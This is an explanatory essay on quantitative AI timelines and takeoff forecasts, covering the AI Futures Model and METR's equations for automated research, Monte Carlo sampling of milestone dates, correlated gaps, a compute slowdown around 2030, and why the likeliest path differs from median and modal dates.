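This step sets a target but not a date. The date depends on how fast effective compute grows, which depends on how much AI speeds up research. A trend line over calendar time combines the growth of effective compute with the effect of that compute on capability. Time horizons can grow exponentially with effective compute and still grow faster than exponentially over calendar time, because automating research speeds up the growth of effective compute.

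### The equations of the AI Futures Model

The simulation works through the following steps at each moment, then moves forward and repeats them.

**Effective compute.** In symbols, effective compute is

E = C × S

where C is training compute and S is software efficiency. C follows a schedule that the forecasters supply for each calendar year. The rest of the model works out how S changes.

**Share of coding automated.** The fraction of coding tasks that AI can do, *A*, follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve in the logarithm of effective compute:

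A = 1.05 / (1 + e^(−k(ln E − ln E_mid))), up to a maximum of 1

E_mid is the effective compute at the middle of the curve, and *k* sets how steep it is. The forecasters choose these two values so that *A* reaches 1 at the AC threshold and the model reproduces their estimate of today's coding uplift. An ordinary logistic curve approaches 100 percent but never reaches it. The 1.05 raises the ceiling to 105 percent, so full automation happens at a finite level of capability.

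The link between automation and effective compute comes from Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. His *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates that going from automating 20 percent of cognitive tasks to automating all of them takes 10,000 times as much effective compute. The AI Futures Model applies the link only to coding.

**Coding labour.** People and AI systems both contribute to each coding task *i*:

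G(i) = P(i) + η(i) × K(i)

G(i) is the total labour on the task, P(i) is the human labour, K(i) is the compute that runs AI coders on it, and η(i) is how much coding a unit of that compute produces. η(i) is zero until effective compute is high enough to automate the task. After that it keeps rising as a power of effective compute, so AI systems continue to get more efficient at tasks they can already do. The model divides people and compute among the tasks in the most productive way, then combines all the tasks:

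L = (∫ G(i)^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

L is the company's total coding labour. The integral runs over all tasks, and ρ sets how well extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. When ρ is −2, it hardly can, so the tasks that still need people limit how much extra work on the others adds to L.

In an idealised case, AI does a fraction *A* of the tasks instantly and all the human coders move to the rest. L then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − A)^1.5. This factor grows steeply as the last tasks are automated, from 2.8 when AI does half the tasks to about 32 when it does 90 percent.

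**Experiment throughput.** A hundred coders working side by side don't finish a project in a hundredth of the time. The model therefore raises L to a power λ of about 0.5, which turns a hundredfold increase in coding labour into a tenfold one. It then combines labour with the compute available for experiments, Cₓ:

X = [w × (Cₓ^ζ)^κ + (1 − w) × (L^λ)^κ]^(1/κ)

X is experiment throughput, the rate at which the company completes useful experiments. *w* is the weight on compute. ζ, which is 0.65 by default, makes each additional unit of compute less useful than the last. κ plays the role that ρ played for coding tasks, and its median estimate is −0.155.

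Because κ is negative, even infinite coding labour would speed up research only by a finite factor if compute for experiments stayed the same. The forecasters' 90 percent interval for that factor runs from 2 to 201. A company that automated all its coding would soon be waiting for its experiments to run if the factor were near 2, but could keep speeding up its research for a long time if it were near 201.

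**Research taste.** The model also tracks how good the company is at choosing its experiments. It gives the median human researcher a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations above the median, a taste of 3.7. For an AI, it first calculates a position on this scale, *s*, and then the taste that goes with it:

s = a × log E + c

T(AI) = 3.7^(s/3.1)

The parameter *a* is how many standard deviations of taste an AI gains for a given proportional increase in effective compute, and *c* sets the taste of an AI at the AC threshold. AI systems replace researchers with worse taste than theirs, and the company's taste, T, is the average over those who remain. T rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, then faster once the whole company relies on the AI's judgement.

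The second formula assumes that every standard deviation multiplies taste by the same amount. A survey with 12 respondents offered some support for this within the human range. Beyond that range, the formula is extrapolation, although the model slows the growth of taste as it approaches a limit. Without the limit, an AI 9.3 standard deviations above the median would have about 51 times (3.7³) the median researcher's taste.

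**Research effort.** The number of experiments and their quality multiply:

R = T × X

R is research effort, and doubling research taste has the same effect on it as doubling the rate of experiments. Averaging researchers' taste is a crude way to measure a company's taste, because a few excellent researchers may set the direction for everyone else.

**Software progress.** Research effort improves software, and improvements get harder to find:

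dS/dt = R × S^(1−β)

dS/dt is the rate at which software efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by S gives a proportional growth rate of R/S^β. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If β is above zero and research effort stays constant, growth slows down.

The AI 2027 timelines model had no equivalent of β. Its developers later realised they had assumed that a permanent doubling of research speed would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. If β is 0.315, the value in the AI Futures Project's median case, and steadily growing research effort is permanently doubled, efficiency grows faster at first and then drifts back to its old growth rate. Software ends up about 9 times (2^(1/0.315)) as efficient as it would have been. The new model's median-parameter run reaches a superhuman coder five years later than the old model's. This correction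 and lower estimates of how much early AI systems speed up research together account for about two of those years.

The rise in S increases effective compute, which automates more coding tasks, makes AI coders more efficient and improves the AI's research taste. These changes raise research effort, which increases S again. The AC's arrival date is the date on which E passes E_AC.

### When better taste is enough to keep speeding up progress

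After AI systems take over all research, more coding labour adds less and less, because compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck. The AI Futures Project therefore asks whether improvements in research taste alone could keep speeding up progress, which it calls a "taste-only singularity".

To find the condition, hold compute and coding labour constant. Let *m* be the number of times research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. Taste is then proportional to S^m, and so is research effort. The growth rate of software becomes

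R / S^β ∝ S^(m − β)

It rises as software improves if *m* is greater than β, meaning that taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. If *m* is less than β, each round of progress is slower than the last.

The forecasters express the same condition as the ratio, *b*, between the lengths of successive doublings of the speed-up from AI. A doubling of software takes 2^(β − m) times as long as the previous doubling of software. One doubling of taste requires 1/m doublings of software, so

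b = 2^((β − m)/m) = 2^(β/m − 1)

When *b* is below 1, the doubling times form the same kind of shrinking series as in superexponential time horizons. In the median case, β is 0.315 and *m* is 0.248, which makes *b* about 1.2. Each doubling would then take about 20 percent longer than the one before, so taste alone could not sustain an acceleration.

The runs vary a good deal around the median. In 38 percent of the simulations, *b* is below 1 and each doubling is faster than the last. In 17 percent, it is below 0.7, roughly the value in the AI 2027 takeoff model. If *b* stayed at 0.5, the lowest value the formula allows, infinitely many doublings would take twice as long as the first. The forecasters don't literally expect this, since their full model includes limits on taste and on software.

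A path has a taste-only singularity if AI research can sustain its own pace without more hardware. Paths without one can still reach superintelligence quickly, because compute keeps growing and coding keeps getting more efficient.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Houlden, uses a closely related condition, in which progress accelerates after full automation if and only if a parameter *r* is greater than 1. The value of *r* depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and on how much researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. In the AI Futures Model, the ratio m/β plays much the same role and has a median-case value of about 0.8, whereas the AI 2027 takeoff model used 2.77 and 1.56 for *r* at different points.

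The AI Futures Project attributes most of the change to a lower estimate of how fast AI systems improve at research taste, the quantity it had no benchmark for.

### METR's two equations

METR's model keeps the feedback loop but needs only two equations:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E_half))

As before, S is software efficiency and C × S is effective compute, but L now stands for human labour only. *f* is the fraction of AI research tasks that AI can do. α and ζ set how much research output rises with labour and with compute. β again measures how much harder improvements become to find. σ(x) is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). E_half is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* sets how quickly further progress turns into automation.

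The term L/(1 − f) comes from assuming that AI does its share of the tasks so fast that they never cause a delay. People then work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets twice as many people when AI can do half the tasks, and a hundred times as many when it can do 99 percent.

The effect on research is much smaller than a hundredfold because α is small. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, α is about 0.2, and 100^0.2 is about 2.5. Most of the growth in research output on such a path must come from compute and any increase in the number of researchers.

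A calculation shows how the second equation produces a date. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. If 1/v is 3, going from 50 to 99 percent automation requires effective compute to rise by a factor of 99³, or almost a million. In his model, software efficiency is growing about fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, so effective compute is growing about 13-fold a year.

ln(99³) / ln(13) ≈ 5.4 years

A path that began January 2026 at 50 percent, the top of Kwa's range, would reach 99 percent in spring 2031 if both rates held. Most of his paths begin lower, and compute growth slows after 2029, so the full model's median is later, in 2032.

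Several of the differences from the AI Futures Model are deliberate simplifications, and most of them make Kwa's forecast more conservative.

| | AI Futures Model | METR's model |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Can set the AC threshold | Not used |
| Full automation | All coding, at the AC threshold | Never reached |
| Tasks AI can already do | AI starts somewhat faster than people and keeps improving | Never a bottleneck |
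| Extra work on one task in place of another | Helps slightly | Doesn't help |
| Unlimited compute, fixed labour | Finite speed-up | Unlimited speed-up |
| Research taste | A separate skill that can become superhuman | Early taste counts as part of the planning in coding |

Kwa's model doesn't use the time horizon, so he doesn't have to choose a value for *d*, which alone could move the AC's arrival from 2028 to 2049 in the AI Futures Model. He instead uses the current growth rate of software efficiency as a direct input. He names two key uncertainties, which are how effective compute translates into automation, which he still has to estimate, and how to measure progress in software.

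Kwa's assumptions are otherwise cautious, but his treatment of compute pushes towards earlier dates. He multiplies powers of labour and compute (the Cobb–Douglas form in economics), which implies that enough compute could make research arbitrarily fast. Lifland finds that implausible. Kwa thinks the choice matters little here, because the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period he simulates.

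Dropping research taste matters more. This model has a counterpart to the test for a taste-only singularity. With human labour and compute constant, doubling software can raise L/(1 − f) by a factor of at most 2^v, so research can keep accelerating only if α*v* is greater than β. In Kwa's ranges, α*v* is at most about 0.23 and β is at least 0.3, so progress can't speed up through software improvements alone on any path he samples. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how fast AI would improve after taking over research, and Kwa doesn't use it to forecast takeoff.

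Even so, most of its runs show AI software becoming between 1,000 and 10 million times more efficient by 2035, with research output 300 to 3,000 times higher. These results depend on the assumed feedback from automation but not on superexponential time horizons or superhuman research taste, so a reader who rejects both of those still has reason to take very fast progress seriously. Kwa doubts that anyone can test the feedback assumption against past data. AI did too little AI research before 2025 for the effect to be measured.

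## How are paths sampled, and how do the dates on one path depend on each other?

The equations produce one history from each set of input numbers, so the spread of dates in a Monte Carlo forecast depends on how the modeller samples those numbers.

### Drawing the numbers

The modeller first chooses a probability distribution for each uncertain parameter. In METR's model, Kwa uses triangular distributions, which rise in a straight line to a peak, fall in a straight line after it, and give zero probability to values outside a fixed range. In all his paths, β, the difficulty of finding further software improvements, is between 0.3 and 1. Lifland and Jurkovic mostly use lognormal distributions, which have no upper limit. Eighty percent of Lifland's draws for the time horizon a superhuman coder needs fall between one month and 1,200 years.

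Some draws determine which rule a path follows. In the same AI 2027 model, Lifland gives a 45 percent chance to superexponential growth of the time horizon, 45 percent to exponential growth and 10 percent to subexponential growth. Each run draws one of these at the start and uses it for the whole path.

The modeller also decides which draws are correlated. Kwa draws his basic quantities independently, and calculates α and ζ, the returns to labour and compute, from two of them. These are the sum of α and ζ, between 0.8 and 1, and labour's share of that sum, between 0.12 and 0.35. If the sum is 0.9, raising labour's share from 0.2 to 0.3 raises α from 0.18 to 0.27 and lowers ζ from 0.72 to 0.63. Paths with high returns to labour therefore tend to have lower returns to compute.

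The number of runs determines how precisely the computer can estimate a probability. If the true share of runs that reach a milestone by some date is *p*, the share among N sampled runs typically misses it by about

√(p(1 − p) / N)

When *p* is one half, this error is 8 percentage points with 40 runs and half a point with 10,000. More runs reduce only this error. If a range is wrong, the estimate will still be wrong after a million draws, even though its sampling error will be very small.

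### One path worked by hand

Kwa's model is small enough to run roughly by hand. Suppose the computer draws the α of 0.18 and ζ of 0.72 above, along with a β of 0.6 and a 1/v of 3. (A higher 1/v means each step in automation needs more effective compute.) On this path, AI can do 35 percent of AI research tasks in January 2026.

Software efficiency starts out growing fivefold a year, as it does on every path. To update its growth rate, compare each input with its January 2026 value:

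growth rate = ln 5 × (labour per remaining task)^α × (compute)^ζ × (software efficiency)^(−β)

By January 2027, human labour has doubled and compute is 2.6 times as large. Software is about 4.7 times as efficient, and AI can do 55 percent of tasks. More labour per remaining task multiplies the growth rate of software efficiency by 1.21, and more compute multiplies it by 1.99, but the increasing difficulty of finding improvements multiplies it by 0.40. The product is about 0.95, so software efficiency grows almost as fast as before.

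Repeating the calculation year by year gives the whole path. Labour and compute keep their early growth rates through 2029. After that, labour grows 10 percent a year, and compute grows about twofold a year at first, then gradually more slowly.

| Start of year | Share of tasks AI can do | Software growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 35% | 4.7-fold |
| 2027 | 55% | 4.6-fold |
| 2028 | 74% | 4.7-fold |
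| 2029 | 87% | 4.8-fold |
| 2030 | 94% | 4.1-fold |
| 2031 | 97% | 3.3-fold |
| 2032 | 98% | 3.0-fold |

The path passes 99 percent around the end of 2032, and the computer records that date. If the next draw changes only 1/v, to 2, the path passes 99 percent around the start of 2030, about three years earlier. Both values of 1/v are well inside Kwa's range.

### No chance events during a run

Kwa's equations and those of the AI Futures Model contain no random term, so once the parameters are drawn, they determine every later date on the path. The AI 2027 models also draw their random quantities first and then calculate. The randomness in all these models therefore represents what the forecaster doesn't know at the start, not chance events along the way.

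Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in their forecast that there would be no large catastrophe such as a pandemic or nuclear war, no slowdown imposed by governments or the companies themselves, and no serious disruption of supply chains. They accounted for geopolitics and the wider economy only afterwards, in their all-things-considered forecasts.

The missing events include discoveries of new methods that would help AI companies. Kwa points out that companies have found several things to scale up in turn, including training on text, reinforcement learning and the computation an AI uses when it answers. He thinks one or two more could keep progress going. Such a method would arrive at a particular time or not at all, but his equations include only smooth growth.

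In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered in the AI Futures Project's account of its model whether to treat new paradigms as a yearly chance of changing the trend's slope. If that chance were 10 percent, 41 percent of runs would have at least one such change within five years (1 − 0.9⁵). Two runs with identical parameters could then diverge in 2028 because only one had a breakthrough.

Uncertainty about total progress grows more slowly when it comes from independent random events each year than when it comes from not knowing a constant rate. Suppose progress averages 1 unit a year. If the annual rate is constant but uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard deviation of total progress after nine years is 9 × 0.3, or 2.7 units. If the average is known but each year's progress varies independently with the same standard deviation, good and bad years partly cancel, and the standard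 deviation of the total is only √9 × 0.3, or 0.9 units.

A modeller can widen the parameter ranges to make up for events the model leaves out. That may give a sensible spread of dates for one milestone, but the luck of each draw, good or bad, then lasts for the whole simulation, while a real company might have two excellent years and then a bad one. The dates on a simulated path therefore tend to be more strongly correlated than they would be if luck could change along the way.

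### Why a median line need not be a path

Forecasters often summarise thousands of paths with a line through the middle and a shaded band around it. They calculate both separately for each date. The line shows the median of all the paths' values on that date, and the band covers the range between, for example, the 10th and 90th percentiles.

Three runs are enough to show the effect. The numbers are levels of capability on an arbitrary scale.

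| Run | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow start, late surge | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Steady growth | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Early lead, then a near-stall | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |
| **Median line** | **2** | **3.5** | **6** |

The median line follows the steady run in year 1, the early leader in year 2 and the steady run again in year 3. None of the three runs has the median line's values of 2, 3.5 and 6. If runs never crossed, the same run would be in the middle at every date and the median line would match it. Runs cross whenever some start slowly and speed up later.

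A band has the same problem. An 80 percent band contains 80 percent of runs on each date, but not necessarily the same runs. In the three-gap example, where each gap has a median of 2 years, any one gap has an 80 percent chance of falling between 0.7 and 5.6 years. If the gaps are independent, the chance that all three do is 0.8³, or 51 percent, so almost half the paths have at least one gap outside that range.

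Median dates for successive milestones can mislead in the same way. A median-parameter run, which sets every gap to its median of 2 years, reaches milestones A, B and C at 2, 4 and 6 years. If the gaps are independent, however, the median dates over all runs are about 2, 4.6 and 7.2 years, because an occasional very long gap delays every later milestone and no gap can be short enough to compensate. A reader who subtracts B's median date from C's would get 2.6 years for the gap between them, although the median gap is 2.

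Kwa avoids some of these problems by drawing 40 paths separately on his charts. On paths where automation is nearly complete by 2030, the combined pool of human and AI coders has much less compute per coder than today. On paths that get there around 2035, compute per coder is about the same as today. A band would hide this pattern, and a median line for compute per coder would mix the two kinds of path.

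### Adding gaps in a chain

The way a modeller links the milestones partly determines how strongly the dates on a path depend on each other. The AI 2027 takeoff model adds up separate gaps between successive milestones. For each gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how long people would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI and with a fixed supply of compute. They then divided that time by a research speed-up that grows as AI systems improve.

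Lifland gives a simple version in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI risk research. If people alone would need three years and AI makes research five times as fast, the work takes three fifths of a year. The speed-up also rises during the gap, so the full simulation has to add up many short stretches at different speeds. If the speed-up grows by the same proportion with each equal share of the work, the sum is

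time = H × (1/m₁ − 1/m₂) / ln(m₂/m₁)

H is the time people would need, and m₁ and m₂ are the speed-ups at the start and end of the gap. Putting the published medians into this formula gives the following times.

| Gap | People alone | Speed-up | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 4.8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 3.6 months |
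| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 1.9 months |

The gaps get longer in human time but shorter in calendar time. The calendar gaps add up to a little over ten months, so a chain that starts in March 2027 reaches superintelligence in January 2028. The simulation's median was later, April 2028, because a few very long gaps pull the median of the total above the sum of the medians, as in the three-gap example.

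For the last gap, the forecasters' 80 percent range for people working alone runs from 2.4 years to a million years. With the same speed-ups, the range becomes a day and a half to almost 1,700 years. It is so wide that the final date depends mostly on how hard the last gap turns out to be, and on many paths the earlier gaps hardly affect that date.

The estimate for the first gap combines several scenarios. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman AI researcher, which makes the gap zero. They gave 25 percent to a scenario where the missing skills need new training exercises but no extra compute, which they thought would take people about 2 years. They gave the remaining 60 percent to scenarios that would take people about 5 years, either because the training needs much more compute or because crossing the gap is an unsolved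 scientific problem.

A chain like this does not model how its starting point came about. Every simulation begins in March 2027, whatever made it possible to build a superhuman coder by then. Kokotajlo and Lifland used their judgement to account for some of that history, reasoning that most obstacles serious enough to prevent a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would also have prevented a superhuman coder in 2027. They therefore expected the remaining gap to take people years, not decades. That reasoning makes sense for an early start, but they would have had to estimate the gap again for a superhuman coder in 2035.

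Modellers can also build dependence into a chain directly. Lifland and Jurkovic did this by sampling the gaps between RE-Bench and the superhuman coder with a positive correlation. They had to choose the strength of that correlation themselves, because nothing in the chain determines it.

### One shared state

The AI Futures Model uses the same parameters and the same effective compute to calculate the date of every milestone, rather than adding up separate estimates of the gaps between them. The time between an Automated Coder and a Superhuman AI Researcher therefore follows from the equations. If an AI has excellent research taste by the time it can do all the coding, it reaches both milestones at once.

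The AI 2027 takeoff model did not include compute growth, so a run with weak software progress could stall for decades. In the AI Futures Model, compute keeps growing, and many of those runs eventually reach superintelligence as a result. The AI Futures Project credits this growth for the newer model's lower probability of both very fast and very slow takeoffs.

The simplest kind of shared state lengthens or shortens all the gaps on a path together. For example, a single measure of capability might rise at a constant but uncertain rate, with A, B and C at equally spaced thresholds. A path that takes half the median time to reach A then also takes half the median time over each later gap. In the three-gap example, each gap keeps the same distribution as before, but all three gaps on a path are equal.

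| | Independent gaps | Gaps that move together |
|---|---|---|
| 80 percent range for reaching C | About 4 to 14 years | About 2 to 17 years |
| Median | About 7.2 years | 6 years |
| Mean | 8.3 years | 8.3 years |
| Median wait for C if A takes 1 year | 4.6 more years | 2 more years |

Independent gaps give a narrower range because a long gap and a short one often offset each other. Gaps that move together never do. If *s* is the standard deviation of one gap and *r* is the correlation between any two, the standard deviation of the total is

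s × √(3(1 + 2r))

If each of three gaps has a standard deviation *s* of 2.6 years, their total has a standard deviation of 4.5 years when the correlation *r* between gaps is 0, 6.4 years when it is 0.5, and 7.8 years when it is 1. A modeller who treats positively correlated gaps as independent will therefore be too confident about the final date, even if the range for each gap is right.

The last row of the table matters most to a forecaster watching events unfold. If A arrives early and the gaps are independent, the forecaster learns nothing about how long B and C will take. If the gaps move together, an early A means B and C will come quickly too.

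### Do early dates come with fast takeoffs?

Real models fall between these two extremes. In 17 percent of all runs of the December 2025 AI Futures Model with Lifland's parameters, better research taste alone would shrink doubling times at least as fast as in the AI 2027 model. Among runs that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35 percent.

An early superhuman coder thus roughly doubles the chance of these aggressive dynamics. The same figures can be turned around with Bayes' rule. A run with aggressive dynamics is about 2.6 times as likely to reach a superhuman coder in 2027 as a run without them:

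(0.35 / 0.17) / (0.65 / 0.83) ≈ 2.6

Even so, 65 percent of the early runs have slower dynamics than the AI 2027 model, although their takeoffs can still be fast. The shares also depend on parameters from December 2025, several of which the AI Futures Project has since changed.

The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for the link. First, some parameters affect automation both before and after the superhuman coder, such as how much waiting for experiments delays research. On a path where this bottleneck is mild, AI coders help more both before and after full automation. Second, the forecasters specified a correlation between the parameters for how quickly coding improves and those for how quickly research taste improves, so part of the difference between 17 and 35 percent comes from that choice.

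Lifland defends the general idea in the AXRP interview. Much of his uncertainty about both periods comes from not knowing how much capability a given amount of compute and research produces. If coding were fully automated within a year, that would suggest that automating it didn't require very much of either, and the remaining steps to superintelligence would probably require less too. The argument is plausible if the later steps resemble the earlier ones. It barely applies to an obstacle that affects research taste but not coding.

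Kokotajlo has doubts about the correlation. He wrote in December 2025 that part of him expects takeoff to be extremely fast if it comes late, because companies would have built up vast amounts of compute by then. He also expects whatever methods first cross the threshold to use compute inefficiently, which would leave much room for quick improvement. He wanted to think about the correlation more, and in the meantime he sketched his own takeoff distribution by eye, moving some probability from the slow end of the model's range to the fast end.

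Whether late paths should have slow or fast takeoffs probably depends on what made them late. If an Automated Coder needs far more effective compute than forecasters expect, Lifland's argument applies and the later milestones are likely to be hard as well. If progress depends on one missing idea, such as a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, compute can accumulate for years, and finding the idea can then lead to very rapid progress. Kokotajlo's story fits the second case. Models whose runs contain no chance events cannot produce a sudden late discovery, so they are likely to miss some of the worlds in which he would be right.

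### The slowdown around 2030

The dates on a path also depend on the calendar, because the models assume that companies can't keep increasing compute and staff at the current pace. Lifland expects investment and chip production to run into limits within a few years unless AI has automated a great deal by then. He says Anthropic has been roughly tripling its research staff, which he considers impossible to sustain into the 2030s. In Kwa's model, growth in labour and compute drops around 2029 or 2030. After publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project lowered its projections for the leading company's compute and staff, which delayed the superhuman coder by about a year in its median-parameter run.

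To see how a slowdown affects the milestone dates, suppose capability starts at zero in January 2026, rises by 2 units a year until the start of 2030, and then rises by half a unit a year. It has reached 8 units when the slowdown begins.

| Threshold | Date with the slowdown | Date without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 units | Mid-2029 | Mid-2029 | None |
| 9 units | Start of 2032 | Mid-2030 | 1.5 years |
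| 11 units | Start of 2036 | Mid-2031 | 4.5 years |

The dates are unevenly spaced even though the thresholds are evenly spaced, because a path that just misses the fast period covers the remaining distance at a quarter of the speed.

This also concentrates probability before the slowdown. Suppose the modeller has no idea where between 6 and 14 units the true threshold is and considers every value equally likely. The chance that the milestone arrives in a given year is the share of possible thresholds that capability passes during that year:

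chance per year = units gained that year / 8

The probability is 2/8, or 25 percent, in 2029 and 0.5/8, or about 6 percent, in each year from 2030 to 2041. The median date is the start of 2034. All thresholds were equally likely, so the spike in 2029 comes entirely from the assumed slowdown. When a forecast peaks in the last years before 2030, part of the peak may have the same cause.

The slowdown also strengthens the link between early milestones and fast takeoffs. Capability takes one year to cover the 2 units between two milestones if it passes both before 2030, and four years if it passes both afterwards. This happens even if the later milestone is no easier on the early path. A chain of gaps would leave out this effect unless the modeller made each gap depend on its start date.

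*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds the same pattern using OpenAI's past compute spending and its own spending forecasts to 2030. The slowdown implied by those forecasts would delay AI reaching a 50 percent time horizon of one month from 2029 to 2033, and longer horizons would be delayed more. The calculation is mainly an illustration and covers one company's plans.

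The effect is milder in Kwa's model, because software improvements continue and AI takes on more of the work. On the path worked by hand above, AI can already do 94 percent of research tasks at the start of 2030. If labour and compute kept growing at their old rates, the path would reach 99 percent around spring 2032. The slowdown delays this by about nine months, to the end of 2032. Research depends on how much compute a company has, which is still large and rising after 2030, so software progress slows gradually rather than dropping to a quarter of its former rate, as in the simple example.

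Some evidence supports placing the slowdown near the end of the decade. Epoch AI's *compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger computing clusters take longer to build. The AI company xAI finished its 300-megawatt (approximately) Colossus cluster in 122 days, but one to two years is more typical at that scale. Data centres of more than a gigawatt usually take several years, and Meta's Hyperion site is expected to take four or five. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* concludes that exponential growth in compute, investment and energy use can probably continue until 2030. That makes a sharp slowdown well before then less likely, but it doesn't establish that one begins in 2030.

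Kwa nevertheless gives every path the same schedule for labour and compute, so the slowdown starts at the same time on all of them. If he drew its start from a range, such as 2028 to 2033, any concentration of dates before 2030 would spread out. Success might also postpone the slowdown, since an AI that did most of a company's research in 2029 could attract a great deal of new investment, while disappointing systems could drive investors away sooner. A fixed schedule gives the company the same compute in 2031 in either case.

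## Why is the likeliest path a poor guide to what will happen?

A simulation produces thousands of paths, so readers naturally ask which is most likely. They could mean any of three things, and each can lead to a different year. A milestone's modal date is its most likely arrival date. The likeliest path is the complete history with the highest probability. A writer builds a step-by-step storyline by choosing the likeliest next event, assuming it happens, and repeating this until the end.

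In an invented example, a company has a 60 percent chance of getting a new training method to work. If the method works, the company reaches a milestone in 2028, 2029 or 2030. If it fails, the company either goes back to its old method and reaches the milestone in 2029, or starts over and reaches it in 2031. The table gives the probability of each complete history.

| Milestone arrives | Method works | Method fails | Total |
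|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 24% | – | 24% |
| 2029 | 18% | 12% | 30% |
| 2030 | 18% | – | 18% |
| 2031 | – | 28% | 28% |

A writer who picks the most likely outcome at each step will have the method work, because that is more likely than failure, and then choose 2028, the most likely year if it works. However, the most likely complete path is that the method fails and the milestone arrives in 2031. The most likely year overall is 2029, although neither of the two paths that lead to it is especially likely.

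The step-by-step storyline can miss the likeliest path because a less likely first step can make the next step much more predictable. The same problem arises when a language model always picks the likeliest next word. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) calls this "myopic" because it doesn't generally produce the likeliest whole text. The modal date can differ from the dates on both paths because a date's probability is the sum of the probabilities of every path that reaches the milestone then.

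### Adding up the likeliest gaps

The three-gap example, which is only an illustration, shows how large the difference can be. Each lognormal gap has a median of 2 years and a log-scale spread of 0.8, and its likeliest length is shorter than its median:

mode = median × e^(−spread²) = 2 × e^(−0.64) ≈ 1.05 years

A writer who gives every gap its most likely length puts A at 1.05 years from now, B at 2.1 and C at 3.2. If the gaps are independent, this is also the most likely path, because a path's probability density is the product of the densities of its three gaps, and each of those densities is at its maximum.

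To find the likeliest date for C, add the gaps first and then look for the peak. The total has a mean of 8.26 years and a standard deviation of 4.52. It is close to lognormal, which gives

spread² ≈ ln(1 + (4.52 / 8.26)²) ≈ 0.26

mode ≈ 8.26 × e^(−3 × 0.26/2) ≈ 5.6 years

The likeliest path therefore reaches C at about 3.2 years, more than two years before C's modal date and four years before its median of about 7.2 years. Fewer than 5 percent of paths reach C that early.

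The likeliest path is a poor guide because the length of each gap between milestones has a skewed distribution, and short gaps rarely make up for long ones. A single gap has a 21 percent chance of being no longer than its mode, which is its likeliest length. The chance that the total is no longer than the sum of the modes is under 5 percent with three independent gaps and under 1 percent with ten. Adding milestones to a chain of likeliest gaps therefore makes its final date less believable.

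If the gaps are perfectly correlated, the total is three times the length of one gap, and its mode is 3.2 years. The chain of modes then gives the right modal date for C, but 79 percent of paths reach C after that date.

Real estimates can be more skewed than this. Lifland's estimate of the gap for complex codebases has a median of 3 months and a spread of about 1.4, which puts its mode at about 13 days. A storyline that used this likeliest length would have AI systems learning to handle complex codebases faster than in more than 90 percent of his draws.

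Project planners make the same mistake with costs and working hours. In *Fallacies and biases when adding effort estimates*, Jørgensen imagines ten programming tasks that each most likely take 15 hours but take 20 on average, because a few run to 40 or 50. The most likely times add up to 150 hours, but there is a 99 percent chance that the tasks take longer in total. When he examined estimates from 44 software companies, 32 had added "most likely" values or single numbers without making clear what they meant, and only two had calculated and added means.

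Jørgensen also compared estimated and actual effort in two sets of real work. On average, 42 software projects took 42 percent more effort than their most likely value, and 440 smaller tasks took 16 percent more. A company that adds up most likely values should expect overruns of about that size, even if it has the most likely value right for every item. He chose the two sets because he had the data, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere.

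One common repair is to estimate a mean for each task from three numbers:

mean = (minimum + 4 × likeliest + maximum) / 6

The formula helps only if the maximum is realistic. In Jørgensen's sample, a typical company set the minimum 20 percent below the most likely value and the maximum 20 percent above it. These differences cancel, so the formula returns the most likely value unchanged.

The error is smaller when the ranges are narrow. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*, part of a guide from the audit office of the US Congress, estimates the cost of 32 unmanned aircraft. The most likely costs of the seven parts of the job add up to $2.47 billion, and the simulated median is only 6 percent higher, at $2.61 billion. But the chance of spending $2.47 billion or less is just 15 percent. For most of the parts, the maximum cost is within about a quarter of the most likely cost. In AI forecasts,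 the ranges for the gaps between milestones often span a factor of eight or more, so adding up the most likely gaps can produce a much larger error.

### Changing the unit changes the path

The likeliest path also depends on the scale the forecaster uses to measure the gaps. A gap can have any length, so the chance that it lasts exactly 1.05 years is zero. The "likeliest" path is therefore the one with the highest probability density, which is probability per unit of the chosen scale, so changing the scale can move the peak.

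In the three-gap example, a one-month window around 1.05 years contains 2.9 percent of gaps and a one-month window around 2 years contains 2.1 percent, so the shorter gap is more likely by this measure. A forecaster who thinks in proportions, as people often do about uncertain delays, would instead compare windows that are each 10 percent of the gap's length. The window around 1.05 years then contains 3.6 percent of gaps and the one around 2 years contains 5 percent, which makes the longer gap more likely.

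On a logarithmic scale, which gives equal ratios equal width, each gap follows a bell curve that peaks at the median of 2 years. The likeliest path on that scale therefore reaches C after 6 years. If a forecaster instead describes each gap by its speed, the likeliest speed is about 0.26 milestones a year, or one every 3.8 years.

| How the forecaster measures each gap | Likeliest gap | Likeliest path reaches C after |
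|---|---|---|
| Length in years | 1.05 years | 3.2 years |
| Logarithm of the length | 2 years | 6 years |
| Speed in milestones per year | 3.8 years | 11.4 years |

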